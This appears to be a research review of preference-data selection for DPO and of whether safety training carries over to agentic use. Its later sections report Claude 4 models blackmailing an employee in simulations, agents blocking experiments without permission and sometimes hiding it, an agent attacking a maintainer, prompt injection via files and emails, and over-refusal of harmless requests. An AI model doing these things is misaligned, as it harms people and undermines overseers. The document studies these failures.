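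The rule ignores how often users send a prompt. Once the training set has plenty of questions about Python loops, another one gets a low score, even if users ask about little else. Longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so Lin and colleagues rescale every gradient to the same size to keep the rule from favouring short responses. They judge the trained model by its overall win rate and reward scores, which don't separately measure how it does on the kinds of prompt the rule passed over.

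### Prompts whose responses vary in quality

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, score a prompt before anyone labels it. They sample five responses from the model, score them with a reward model $r$, and compute the probability that each response would beat each of the others. The preference variance of the prompt is

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\Big(\sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

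where $n$ is the number of responses. The value is 0 when all the responses score the same, and it can't exceed 0.25. If one of the five is far better than four equally poor ones, the variance is about 0.10. If all five are far apart, it is close to 0.25. The score therefore favours prompts on which the model's quality is erratic. It passes over prompts that the model always answers well, but also those that it always answers badly.

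Guo and colleagues support the score with a theorem that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance under the model's own reward. But the proof treats the preferred and rejected responses as independent draws from the model, as if no judge had ranked them. At the start of training, the model's own reward is zero for every response, so the variance is zero and the theorem would imply a zero gradient. Yet DPO on labelled pairs learns from the first step. A second theorem uses the variance that developers can measure, but it adds error terms that can easily exceed 0.25. The evidence for the score is therefore experimental.

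In the main experiments, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on half the prompts from either UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena, a set of real user conversations. They used the half with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. They tested the models on the 805 general instructions of AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' liking for long answers, was 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher for the top half than for the random half in all four combinations of model and dataset. The standard errors were between 1 and 2 points, so the consistent direction of the differences is more persuasive than any single difference.

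Guo and colleagues also compared preference variance with a simpler score, the reward gap between a prompt's best and worst responses. Across two more datasets and three reward model sizes, choosing prompts by variance gave a win rate 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than choosing them by reward gap. They report that this advantage grows when the reward model is weak, but their win rates don't support this. On HH-RLHF, one of the two datasets, the advantage was 2.0 points with the largest reward model and 1.0 with the smallest.

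Guo and colleagues got their most striking result by training Llama on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts by variance, this time with the dataset's original labels. This model reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for one trained on the full dataset. The plain win rates were closer, at 37.0% and 36.4%, and the full-dataset model's plain rate never rose above 36.5% during training. The paper calls the labels human, although an automatic judge scored UltraFeedback's responses. Guo and colleagues did not train on a random tenth, so it is unclear whether the choice of prompts helped or a tenth of the data was enough. They tested only on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of more demanding prompts, and did not measure behaviour on the low-variance prompts they left out.

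### Pairs with a small reward gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select pairs that already have labels. They take a model that has been through preference training and its earlier version, and use the two to compute the DPO reward $s$ of each response. The implicit reward gap is

$$\Delta(x, y_w, y_l) = s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)$$

and they keep the tenth of the pairs with the smallest gaps. The sign counts, so the pairs that the scoring model ranks the wrong way round come first, followed by those it can barely separate.

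Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with smaller gaps give larger updates, because DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is 0.12 for a gap of 2, 0.5 for a gap of zero and 0.88 for a gap of $-2$. But these weights depend on the gap under the model being trained, and Qi and colleagues score the pairs with a different model. The model being trained starts with a gap of zero on every pair, so it weights them all equally at first. The argument therefore holds only if pairs that are hard for one model are also hard for others. Three different scoring models chose sets that worked about equally well, which gives this some support.

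Qi and colleagues used four datasets of between 61,000 and 385,000 pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the DPO model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, and the reward model's accuracy on the reasoning questions of RewardBench. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher.

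| Dataset | Win rate, small gaps | Win rate, random tenth | Win rate, full set | Reasoning, small gaps | Reasoning, random tenth | Reasoning, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.562 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 0.614 | 0.634 | 0.835 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.706 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 0.699 | 0.756 | 0.772 |

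On AlpacaEval 2, the small-gap tenth beat the random tenth on every dataset, by about one point. The random tenth did roughly as well as the full set, and on UltraFeedback its plain win rate was slightly higher, 17.5% against 16.8%. This weakens the top-10% result of Guo and colleagues, because a tenth of the data can evidently match the full set without any special selection.

On Skywork, reward models trained on either the small-gap tenth or the random tenth scored far lower on reasoning than the one trained on the full set, so most of that loss came from having less data. On RLHFlow, the random tenth nearly matched the full set, while the small-gap tenth fell well below both, so the selection itself caused the drop. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the small-gap tenth beat the random tenth for all four datasets, by nearly 14 points on Skywork. Selecting for small gaps thus shifted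 ability from reasoning towards subtle comparisons between chat responses. Qi and colleagues did not test the model on the discarded pairs, but these scores by subject are some evidence of how removing those pairs affected it.

Response length explains part of the benefit. The pairs selected for small gaps were longer than average. Keeping the longest tenth of Skywork gave a total RewardBench score of 0.730, compared with 0.719 for a random tenth and 0.759 for the small-gap pairs.

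### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) make the opposite recommendation in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They split a preference dataset in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute each model's loss on the other half. They average the results over three random splits and count a pair as difficult if its validation loss is high.

For any one scoring model, the validation loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap that Qi and colleagues use. The loss falls as the gap grows, so ranking pairs by loss gives the reverse of ranking them by gap. Gao and colleagues keep the pairs with low loss, which are the ones with large gaps.

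In tests on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training on the easiest 50% or 60% of preference pairs gave better results than training on all of them. This held for every model on both UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on the easiest half gave Mistral 7B a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO. Llama 3 8B reached 24.9%, compared with 18.2%. These two DPO figures came from an earlier paper, but the comparison across all four models used the study's own training runs.

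Gao and colleagues' explanation is that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. With Qwen 2.5 models, the best share of the smaller dataset to train on rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. They also considered whether the difficult pairs were mislabeled. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, which suggests that most were right. But the test can't rule out a substantial minority of errors, because if a fifth of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would have corrected that fifth and spoiled the rest. They judge two of the three hardest pairs they print to be mislabeled.

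Gao and colleagues tested mathematics, a skill whose examples the filter tends to remove. The easiest pairs involved simple tasks, often with a rejected response full of giggling and emojis, while pairs near the limit of the model's ability involved long sums or translation from Japanese to Filipino. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Mistral model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after DPO on the easiest half of the pairs. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored lower with the easiest half than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of mathematical examples and to formatting, because the Mistral model often gave a correct answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept. They report no comparable test of translation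 or of languages other than English.

### Prompts that the model answers badly

Developers can also have a model generate both responses in each pair, with a reward model picking the best and worst of several attempts. This is called self-play. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, studied which prompts are useful for it. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the mean reward of $N$ sampled responses,

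$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x, y_j)$$

with $N = 10$. A low mean counts as difficult, so keeping high means favours prompts that the model already answers well.

This score may not be comparable across prompts, because reward models are trained on preference pairs, which never compare responses to different prompts. A low mean could reflect the type of prompt as much as the quality of the answers. Xiao and colleagues checked the score against GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, and the two fell in the same quarter for more than 85% of the sampled prompts. Two reward models also ranked the prompts similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.72. The scores are therefore unlikely to be pure noise, though both reward models could share a bias.

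In one study, researchers trained a Tülu 3 8B model and Mistral 7B Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. For Tülu, training on the hardest quarter of the prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with an average of 29.5% for three equally large samples of the easier prompts. For Mistral, the figures were 26.0% and 28.6%. Adding the hardest quarter to the rest of the data slightly lowered both models' win rates.

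Tülu scored 38.9% when trained on only the easiest 30% of the prompts, against 34.4% with the full set and 33.5% with a random 30%. The easiest prompts also gave the best result on Arena-Hard, with 40.1% against 38.8% for the full set and 34.1% for the random subset, which is reassuring because Arena-Hard's prompts are demanding. They also worked best for Mistral on both benchmarks. However, Xiao and colleagues did not test the models on new prompts like those they had removed.

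The paper tested three ways to make the hard prompts useful instead of dropping them. Moving from easy to hard prompts during training did not help, and neither did choosing the preferred response from 20 attempts instead of 5. Taking the preferred responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made no clear difference in one setting and lowered the win rate to 26.1% in another.

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, hard and easier prompts worked almost equally well, at 34.3% and 34.8%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater capacity. But it has the same base and number of parameters as the Tülu model, so the difference between the two models must come from their earlier training, not their size.

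### How much do the definitions explain?

The four selection studies use the words "difficult" and "informative" for different things.

| Study | What it scores | What it keeps | Share kept | Does the score use the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Variation among a prompt's responses | High variation | 50% or 10% | No |
| Qi and colleagues | Reward gap of a pair | Small or negative gaps | 10% | Yes |
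| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss of a pair | Low loss, so large gaps | 50% or 60% | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mean reward of a prompt's responses | High means | 30% | No |

Some of the conflict comes from equating high preference variance with difficulty. When a reward model picks the best and worst responses to a high-variance prompt, the two differ widely and are easy to tell apart. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the training loss fell fastest on the high-variance half, as it does for the easy pairs of Gao and colleagues, so these two studies largely agree. Guo and colleagues differ from Xiao and colleagues on prompts that the model always answers well, which have low variance but a high mean.

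The findings on small and large reward gaps do conflict, because both studies rank pairs by essentially the same quantity. Qi and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, keeping a tenth of each dataset. Their version of the large-gap method had a lower length-controlled win rate than the small-gap method on all four datasets, and it did no better than a random tenth on any of them. But Gao and colleagues kept at least half the pairs and warn that keeping only the very easiest ones works poorly, so the comparison tested their method where they expect it to fail.

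The choice of model used to score difficulty may also matter. Gao and colleagues score pairs with copies of the model they are going to train, after a short run on the same dataset. Qi and colleagues use a separate model with much more preference training. If that model can barely tell the two responses in a pair apart, the difference may be subtle but worth learning, whereas a pair that is difficult for a briefly trained model may be too hard for it to learn. Gao and colleagues got slightly worse results for a 7-billion-parameter model when they ranked its training pairs with a 3-billion-parameter model than when they used the larger model's own ranking. No study has yet settled the question by training the same model on the easiest and hardest pairs from one ranking while varying the share of pairs kept.

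Both scores also use the label, so selecting pairs by them can distort preferences, as filtering for agreement between two judges does. Suppose 70% of judges prefer response 1 and the scoring model has learned this. The gap is then 0.85 for a pair where the judge chose response 1 and $-0.85$ for a pair where the judge chose response 2. Keeping only negative gaps leaves only the minority's labels and teaches the model that response 2 is better. If only large gaps are kept, all the remaining labels come from the majority, and a 70% preference looks unanimous.

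When Qi and colleagues trained on SHP, whose labels come from people, the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps gave a total RewardBench score of 0.706, but the smallest 5% gave only 0.628. Too little data is an unlikely cause, because that 5% still contains about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the 10% of Skywork that worked well. More plausibly, wrong or minority labels are concentrated among the pairs with the very smallest gaps.

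None of the four scores isolates the quality of the preferred response, which may be what matters most. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

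Preference training favours responses that are common among the preferred ones and rare among the rejected ones. If the preferred responses are mediocre, the model has few good responses to move towards. In one set of experiments, better preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, even when the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses stayed the same. The quality of the rejected responses made little difference.

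A small reward gap can come from two excellent responses or two poor ones, so selecting prompts by reward gap could help on one dataset and harm on another. The theory also fits the success of easy prompts in self-play, where the preferred responses to hard prompts are often weak. It does not explain why replacing those responses with better ones failed to help. Stronger models write differently from an 8-billion-parameter model, which may not be able to learn from answers it would hardly ever produce itself.

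All four studies relied heavily on AlpacaEval 2, whose general instructions are themselves a selected set of prompts. Gao et al. and Xiao et al. also used those prompts to decide what share of the data to keep, so their reported gains on AlpacaEval 2 are probably somewhat too high.

### Reducing the weight of easy pairs

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) keep every preference pair but change how much each one counts. They want to stop models that answer questions about images from describing things that are not there. They argue that models trained with ordinary DPO learn too much from pairs with an obvious error and too little from pairs with a subtle one.

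They measure the difficulty of a pair in two ways, neither of which needs extra training. The first is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's under CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The second is the difference between the log probabilities that an image-and-text model assigns to the two responses. They convert each difference to a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for the easiest pairs. They then add 1 to a weighted average of the two numbers to get a multiplier $\hat\beta$ between 1 and 2, and the loss on the pair becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat\beta\Delta)$.

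The method gives easy pairs less weight only later in training, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as down-weighting them. A pair's influence on the update is proportional to $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta\Delta)$. At the start, when the gap $\Delta$ is zero, the easiest pairs have twice the influence of the hardest (1 versus 0.5). The order reverses once the gap passes about 0.88, and at a gap of 2 an easy pair has about 0.3 times the influence of a hard one. The model therefore learns easy pairs quickly, after which they have little influence, whereas a filter that drops them would remove all evidence about the kinds of prompt they come from.

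Unlike the selection studies, Qiu and colleagues report results at each level of difficulty, including for the easy pairs whose influence their method reduces. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on 90% of a dataset of 180,000 pairs and sorted the other 10% into four groups by difficulty. With both ordinary DPO and their method, the reward stayed lower for the harder groups than for the easier ones. With their method, the reward for easy pairs grew more slowly, and the difference between the easiest and hardest groups was smaller throughout training. Slower learning on easy pairs would narrow that difference by itself, so the smaller difference doesn't show that the model became better at hard pairs. They also report improvements over ordinary DPO on benchmarks of hallucination and general ability.

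### When users select themselves

Companies also collect preferences from users of their products, for instance through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users choose which conversations to label, and their choice may depend partly on how they feel about the answer, which is selection on the outcome. Unlike the developers above, the company does not know the rule that determines which conversations are labeled.

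Suppose 1,000 people read a flattering answer, another 1,000 read a blunt one, and 600 in each group are pleased. If 6% of the pleased readers click thumbs up on the flattering answer but only 2% do on the blunt one, the flattering answer gets 36 thumbs up and the blunt one gets 12. If 2% of the displeased readers in each group click thumbs down, each answer gets 8. Thumbs up then make up 82% of the clicks on the flattering answer and 60% of those on the blunt one, although the same number of readers liked each answer.

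In May 2025, OpenAI described a GPT-4o update that it had withdrawn because the model had become sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, and that it believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The episode is evidence that user ratings are biased, but not that self-selection causes the bias, because agreeable answers could win more approval even if every user rated every answer.

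## Does behaviour trained on chosen situations carry over to real use?

The preference studies above tested their models mainly on chat instructions. Models now also work as agents that call tools, which are functions for actions such as sending an email, running code or changing a record. A developer who collected safety examples when people only chatted with models may have none that involve tools. In that case, prompts involving tools had no chance of being selected for training, so the model's behaviour as an agent depends on how it generalises from chat.

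### The gap in Claude 4's safety training

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described simulated tests that put models in ethical dilemmas. In one test, a model handling a company's email reads that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed the employee over the affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools. Such data had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not cover agentic situations. They think that when the safety data does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from its initial training text, which includes science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet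 4 misbehaved much more often in a test of research sabotage when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The evidence for the gap is partly indirect. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, but it might have done so whatever the cause. Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether the original training had accidentally rewarded misbehaviour, or whether training for abilities such as coding had caused it as a side effect. When they gave a smaller model more reinforcement learning, its alignment improved, which counts against accidental rewards. But that run used only harmlessness tasks, so the improvement is weaker evidence against a side effect of training for abilities.

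### Training on situations like the test

Adding the missing situations to the training data helped only modestly in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots, scenarios built like the tests in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not taken the unethical option. The average rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

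They then changed the responses by adding an instruction to the system message during generation, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training. The resulting responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of only avoiding the unethical option. With the best instruction, the misalignment rate fell to about 3%.

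The difference between 15% and 3% may come partly from which scenarios were kept. In both cases a judge model discarded transcripts in which the model took the unethical option. Without the added instruction, this filter favours scenarios that Claude already handled well, which the model can learn less from. With the instruction, more of the hard scenarios probably pass the filter. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set, but the sets could still contain different scenarios.

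Both rates were measured on the tests that the training scenarios imitated, so neither shows by itself that Claude behaved better elsewhere. Honeypot training did not reduce misalignment on a broader automated assessment that the scenarios did not imitate. Choosing training prompts that resemble a test can therefore make the test less informative, because the score improves more than the behaviour it is meant to measure.

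Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such honeypots, shows the same pattern. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the models differ in many other ways.

### Advice to people who face a dilemma

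Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from prompts that look much less like the tests. In these "difficult advice" prompts, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to loosen a rule that requires human approval before automated defences can affect more than 10% of the network. Claude declines to pick a number, says the decision belongs with the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

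Training on 3 million tokens of advice conversations reduced misalignment on the honeypot tests to about 1%. Training on honeypot scenarios took about 85 million tokens, 28 times as many, to reach the same level. The model trained on advice also did better on the broader assessment than models trained on either 30 or 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios.

This result complicates the rule that training prompts should match the deployment mix. Training on the advice conversations improved the model's behaviour when it worked autonomously, even though the conversations contain no autonomous work. But they differ from the honeypot transcripts in their responses as well as their prompts. Claude made them by drafting and revising a prompt, answering it under an added instruction, and rewriting the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Kutasov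 and colleagues left out individual steps to see which mattered.

| Training prompts | How Claude produced the responses | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, 30 million tokens | No added instruction | 15% |
| Honeypots, about 30 million tokens | Added instruction | 3% |
| Honeypots, about 85 million tokens | Added instruction | 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | Added instruction | 19% |
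| Advice, without revised prompts | Added instruction and rewrite | 2% |
| Advice, all steps, 3 million tokens | Added instruction and rewrite | 1% |

Revising the prompts made no clear difference, since the difference between 2% and 1% is within the margin of error. Rewriting the responses accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Without that step, training on the advice conversations was hardly better than no extra training.

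The comparison between 3 and 85 million tokens is between advice prompts with rewritten responses and honeypots without them, so it does not show that advice prompts are better. Kutasov and colleagues report no honeypot set with rewritten responses. Without rewriting in either set, the honeypots did much better on the tests (3% against 19%), although the honeypot set was also about ten times as large. The experiments do show that prompts unlike the test can be enough when the responses are good.

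Some other training material had no user prompts. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models, which have had only initial training on text, on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. A large mix of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why these methods work.

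### Tools that the model never uses

Kutasov and colleagues took chat tasks for reinforcement learning, most of which contained a harmful request and little or no system message. They added tool definitions and longer, more varied system messages to some of these tasks, but left the user's messages unchanged. The model never needed the tools, and a human was always present in the conversation. Even so, scores on the honeypot tests improved noticeably faster than with the plain chat tasks.

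The main text calls the gain small but significant, although the introduction calls it substantial. Because the system messages and tools changed at the same time, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Some of the new messages described circumstances in which helping with a harmful request might be acceptable, so they may have taught the model to weigh context more carefully. Still, the result suggests that safety prompts should include some of the context found in real use, which takes far less work than building realistic agentic tasks.

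### Newer models in other situations

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with these methods, never misbehaved on the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested it and other recent models in new simulations. In one, an AI company's research agent objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.7 in 2. The Claude models always told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and concealed it in 11.

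Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and developed this one partly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This amounts to selecting prompts on the outcome, so these rates don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in real use. The results do show that a model can score zero on one set of dilemmas and still fail on others.

Models may also behave differently in simulations than in real use because they sometimes recognise simulations. In the 2025 tests, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real. At that time the company had seen no such misbehaviour in real deployments. Lynch and colleagues cite a later case in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into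 accepting it.

### Does a refusal in chat carry over to tools?

Several groups outside Anthropic have compared what models say with what they do when given tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six frontier models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in words while carrying it out through a tool call.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched versions of the same requests, some for plain chat and some for a model with tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. In the ordinary tool version, models made unsafe tool calls on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. The rate was highest for Qwen3 14B. The study's totals imply that this model made unsafe calls on about 62% of the requests it had not refused in chat, so its refusals in chat only weakly predicted its actions. The rate was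 lowest for Command R 7B, but that model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Only the tool versions named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Gupta and colleagues therefore can't attribute the gap to the tools alone. A developer whose users phrase requests differently in the two settings would still face the combined effect of wording and setting.

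They also tested steering. For each model, they computed two difference-of-means vectors between harmful and benign requests, one from chat prompts and one from tool prompts. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.74 to 0.80 for three of the models, but only 0.39 for Command R 7B and 0.21 for Llama 3.1 70B. Steering models that had tools with the chat vector reduced unsafe calls, mostly because the models called tools less. In Mistral 7B and Llama, steering strongly enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the calls on benign requests. They don't report steering with the tool-prompt vector, so we don't know whether better-matched prompts would have reduced harmful calls without also reducing harmless ones.

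Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of chat-only training, because their developers also used other data. In a small direct test, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with ordinary answers, then gave them a tool for looking up information. In three combinations of model and training method, the refusals carried over to harmful tool calls without affecting the benign requests in the test. Among the other models, Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls but used the tool on only 80.7% of benign requests, while Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped using it on benign requests altogether. With one training run per combination, this is only a pilot, but it suggests that chat-only refusals can carry over too little or too widely.

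Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, tested agents that have access to a user's files and email. The user's request was harmless, but an attacker had hidden instructions in a file, email or web page that the agent read while carrying it out. Attacks succeeded in 40% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the same model's rate changed with the software framework that ran it. Wei and colleagues present this as evidence that being safe in chat doesn't make a model safe as an agent, but they did not test the models in chat and rely on other studies for that comparison. Following a hidden instruction is also a different failure from accepting a harmful request. Their results do show that agents encounter harmful text in files, emails and web pages, which a set of harmful user requests would not cover.

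### Reward models on unfamiliar preference data

Reward models also have to score responses to prompts unlike those they were trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. They mainly study training on labels from a weaker model, but the table covers models built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on each dataset's original labels. It gives the percentage of response pairs these models rank correctly on three helpfulness datasets.

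| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

Some datasets are harder than others, so scores can be compared fairly only within a column. On Anthropic Helpful, for example, a model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 11.6 points below one trained on Anthropic Helpful. Across both aims and two families of models, training on a different dataset from the one used for testing lowered scores by an average of 5.22 points.

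We can't attribute this loss to the choice of prompts because, as Le and colleagues caution, the datasets also differ in their responses and in how people or models labelled them. The average HelpSteer3 prompt is more than three times as long as the average prompt in Anthropic Helpful, and its preferred responses are about seven times as long. People labelled the pairs in both datasets, whereas GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. A reward model trained on one set of judges' labels could fail to transfer to another's, even with identical prompts, if the judges would disagree about the same pair.

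Theory can separate some of these factors. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study reinforcement learning with a reward model, known as RLHF. They bound the reward model's average error in deployment by

$$|\text{average error}| \le C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{response}} \times \varepsilon, \qquad C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{E_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)^2\big]}$$

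where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error on the training mix and $w(x)$ is the importance weight of prompt $x$. The factor $C_{\text{response}}$ measures how far the responses have moved from those in the preference data, and it is 1 if they have not moved.

The filter in the earlier example turned a 10% to 90% mix of prompts into an 80% to 20% mix, so the importance weights are 0.125 and 4.5, and $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is about 2.0. The average error in deployment could then be up to about twice $\varepsilon$, even with no change in the responses, though it may be much smaller. If a kind of prompt appears in deployment but not in the training set, as agentic prompts were largely absent from Claude 4's safety data, the weight is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

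### When safety prompts cause needless refusals

Behaviour can also carry over to prompts where nobody wants it. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Some harmless requests use the same words, so the model may also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. In tests, the two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that only sound alarming. The two rates rose together during training. Lu and colleagues say this happened because a change to the parameters that makes refusal more likely for one prompt does the same for other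 prompts that depend on the parameters in a similar way. They measured this similarity between harmful and alarming-sounding requests, and it stayed very high throughout training.

Harmful requests made up less than 5% of that training set, so there were not obviously too many of them. A more likely problem is that the ordinary instructions included few harmless requests that sound harmful. If every alarming prompt in the data comes with a refusal, a model can fit the data equally well by refusing harmful requests or by refusing any request that contains alarming words.

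Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this idea by removing the harm from harmful training requests and keeping the rest. A request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on the harmful requests and Alpaca, a large set of ordinary instructions that was given four times the weight, it refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests. Paraphrasing those requests to be less like the originals lowered the rate to 45%.

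When 248 harmless examples made from the cleaned-up requests replaced the roughly 22,000 Alpaca examples, the same Llama model's refusals of ordinary questions in the Koala test set fell from 57% to 21%, and its refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. A Qwen 2.5 model improved in the same way. Both models still refused more of the Koala questions than before safety training, when the rates were 5% and 3%.

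The mathematics result is surprising because requests about filing cabinets have little to do with arithmetic. The Llama model may have learned to answer prompts in the style of Alpaca and refuse everything else, because style alone was enough to tell the two training sets apart. A burglary request and its harmless version differ only in harm, so style would not separate them. Xue and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their two sets of harmless examples also differ greatly in size.

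The 248 examples are far from representative of what users ask. A representative sample would contain few requests so close to the line between harmful and harmless, and a model learns where that line is from such requests. Training on the 248 examples did weaken the defence a little. On SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, the share that the Llama model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 86% before any safety training.

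## How can a skew from prompt selection be detected?

Developers usually test a steering vector or a trained model on held-out prompts, which they set aside before training. This check misses the skew if the same rule selected both the training and held-out prompts, as the example with two types of prompt showed.

The filter in that example raised the share of type A prompts from 10% to 80%. Suppose steering raises the behaviour by 1.5 points on type A and lowers it by 0.5 on type B. The average effect is then +1.1 on held-out prompts that passed the filter and −0.3 in deployment.

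### Benchmarks are selected too

Using a public benchmark avoids the developer's own selection of prompts but replaces it with the selection made by the benchmark's makers. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that even benchmarks built from WildChat use small sets of difficult prompts that their makers chose to elicit particular behaviours.

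*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared how well selected prompts and a random sample predicted changes in model behavior after release. The selected prompts were OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. For the random sample, the researchers drew ChatGPT conversations uniformly, removed the last response and had a new model write another. In 13 cases, a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a model's release. The random sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7, about what chance would give.

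Prompts chosen because an older model failed on them can also make its successor look too good, through regression to the mean. Selected prompts are still better for studying rare and serious failures, which a random sample may not contain.

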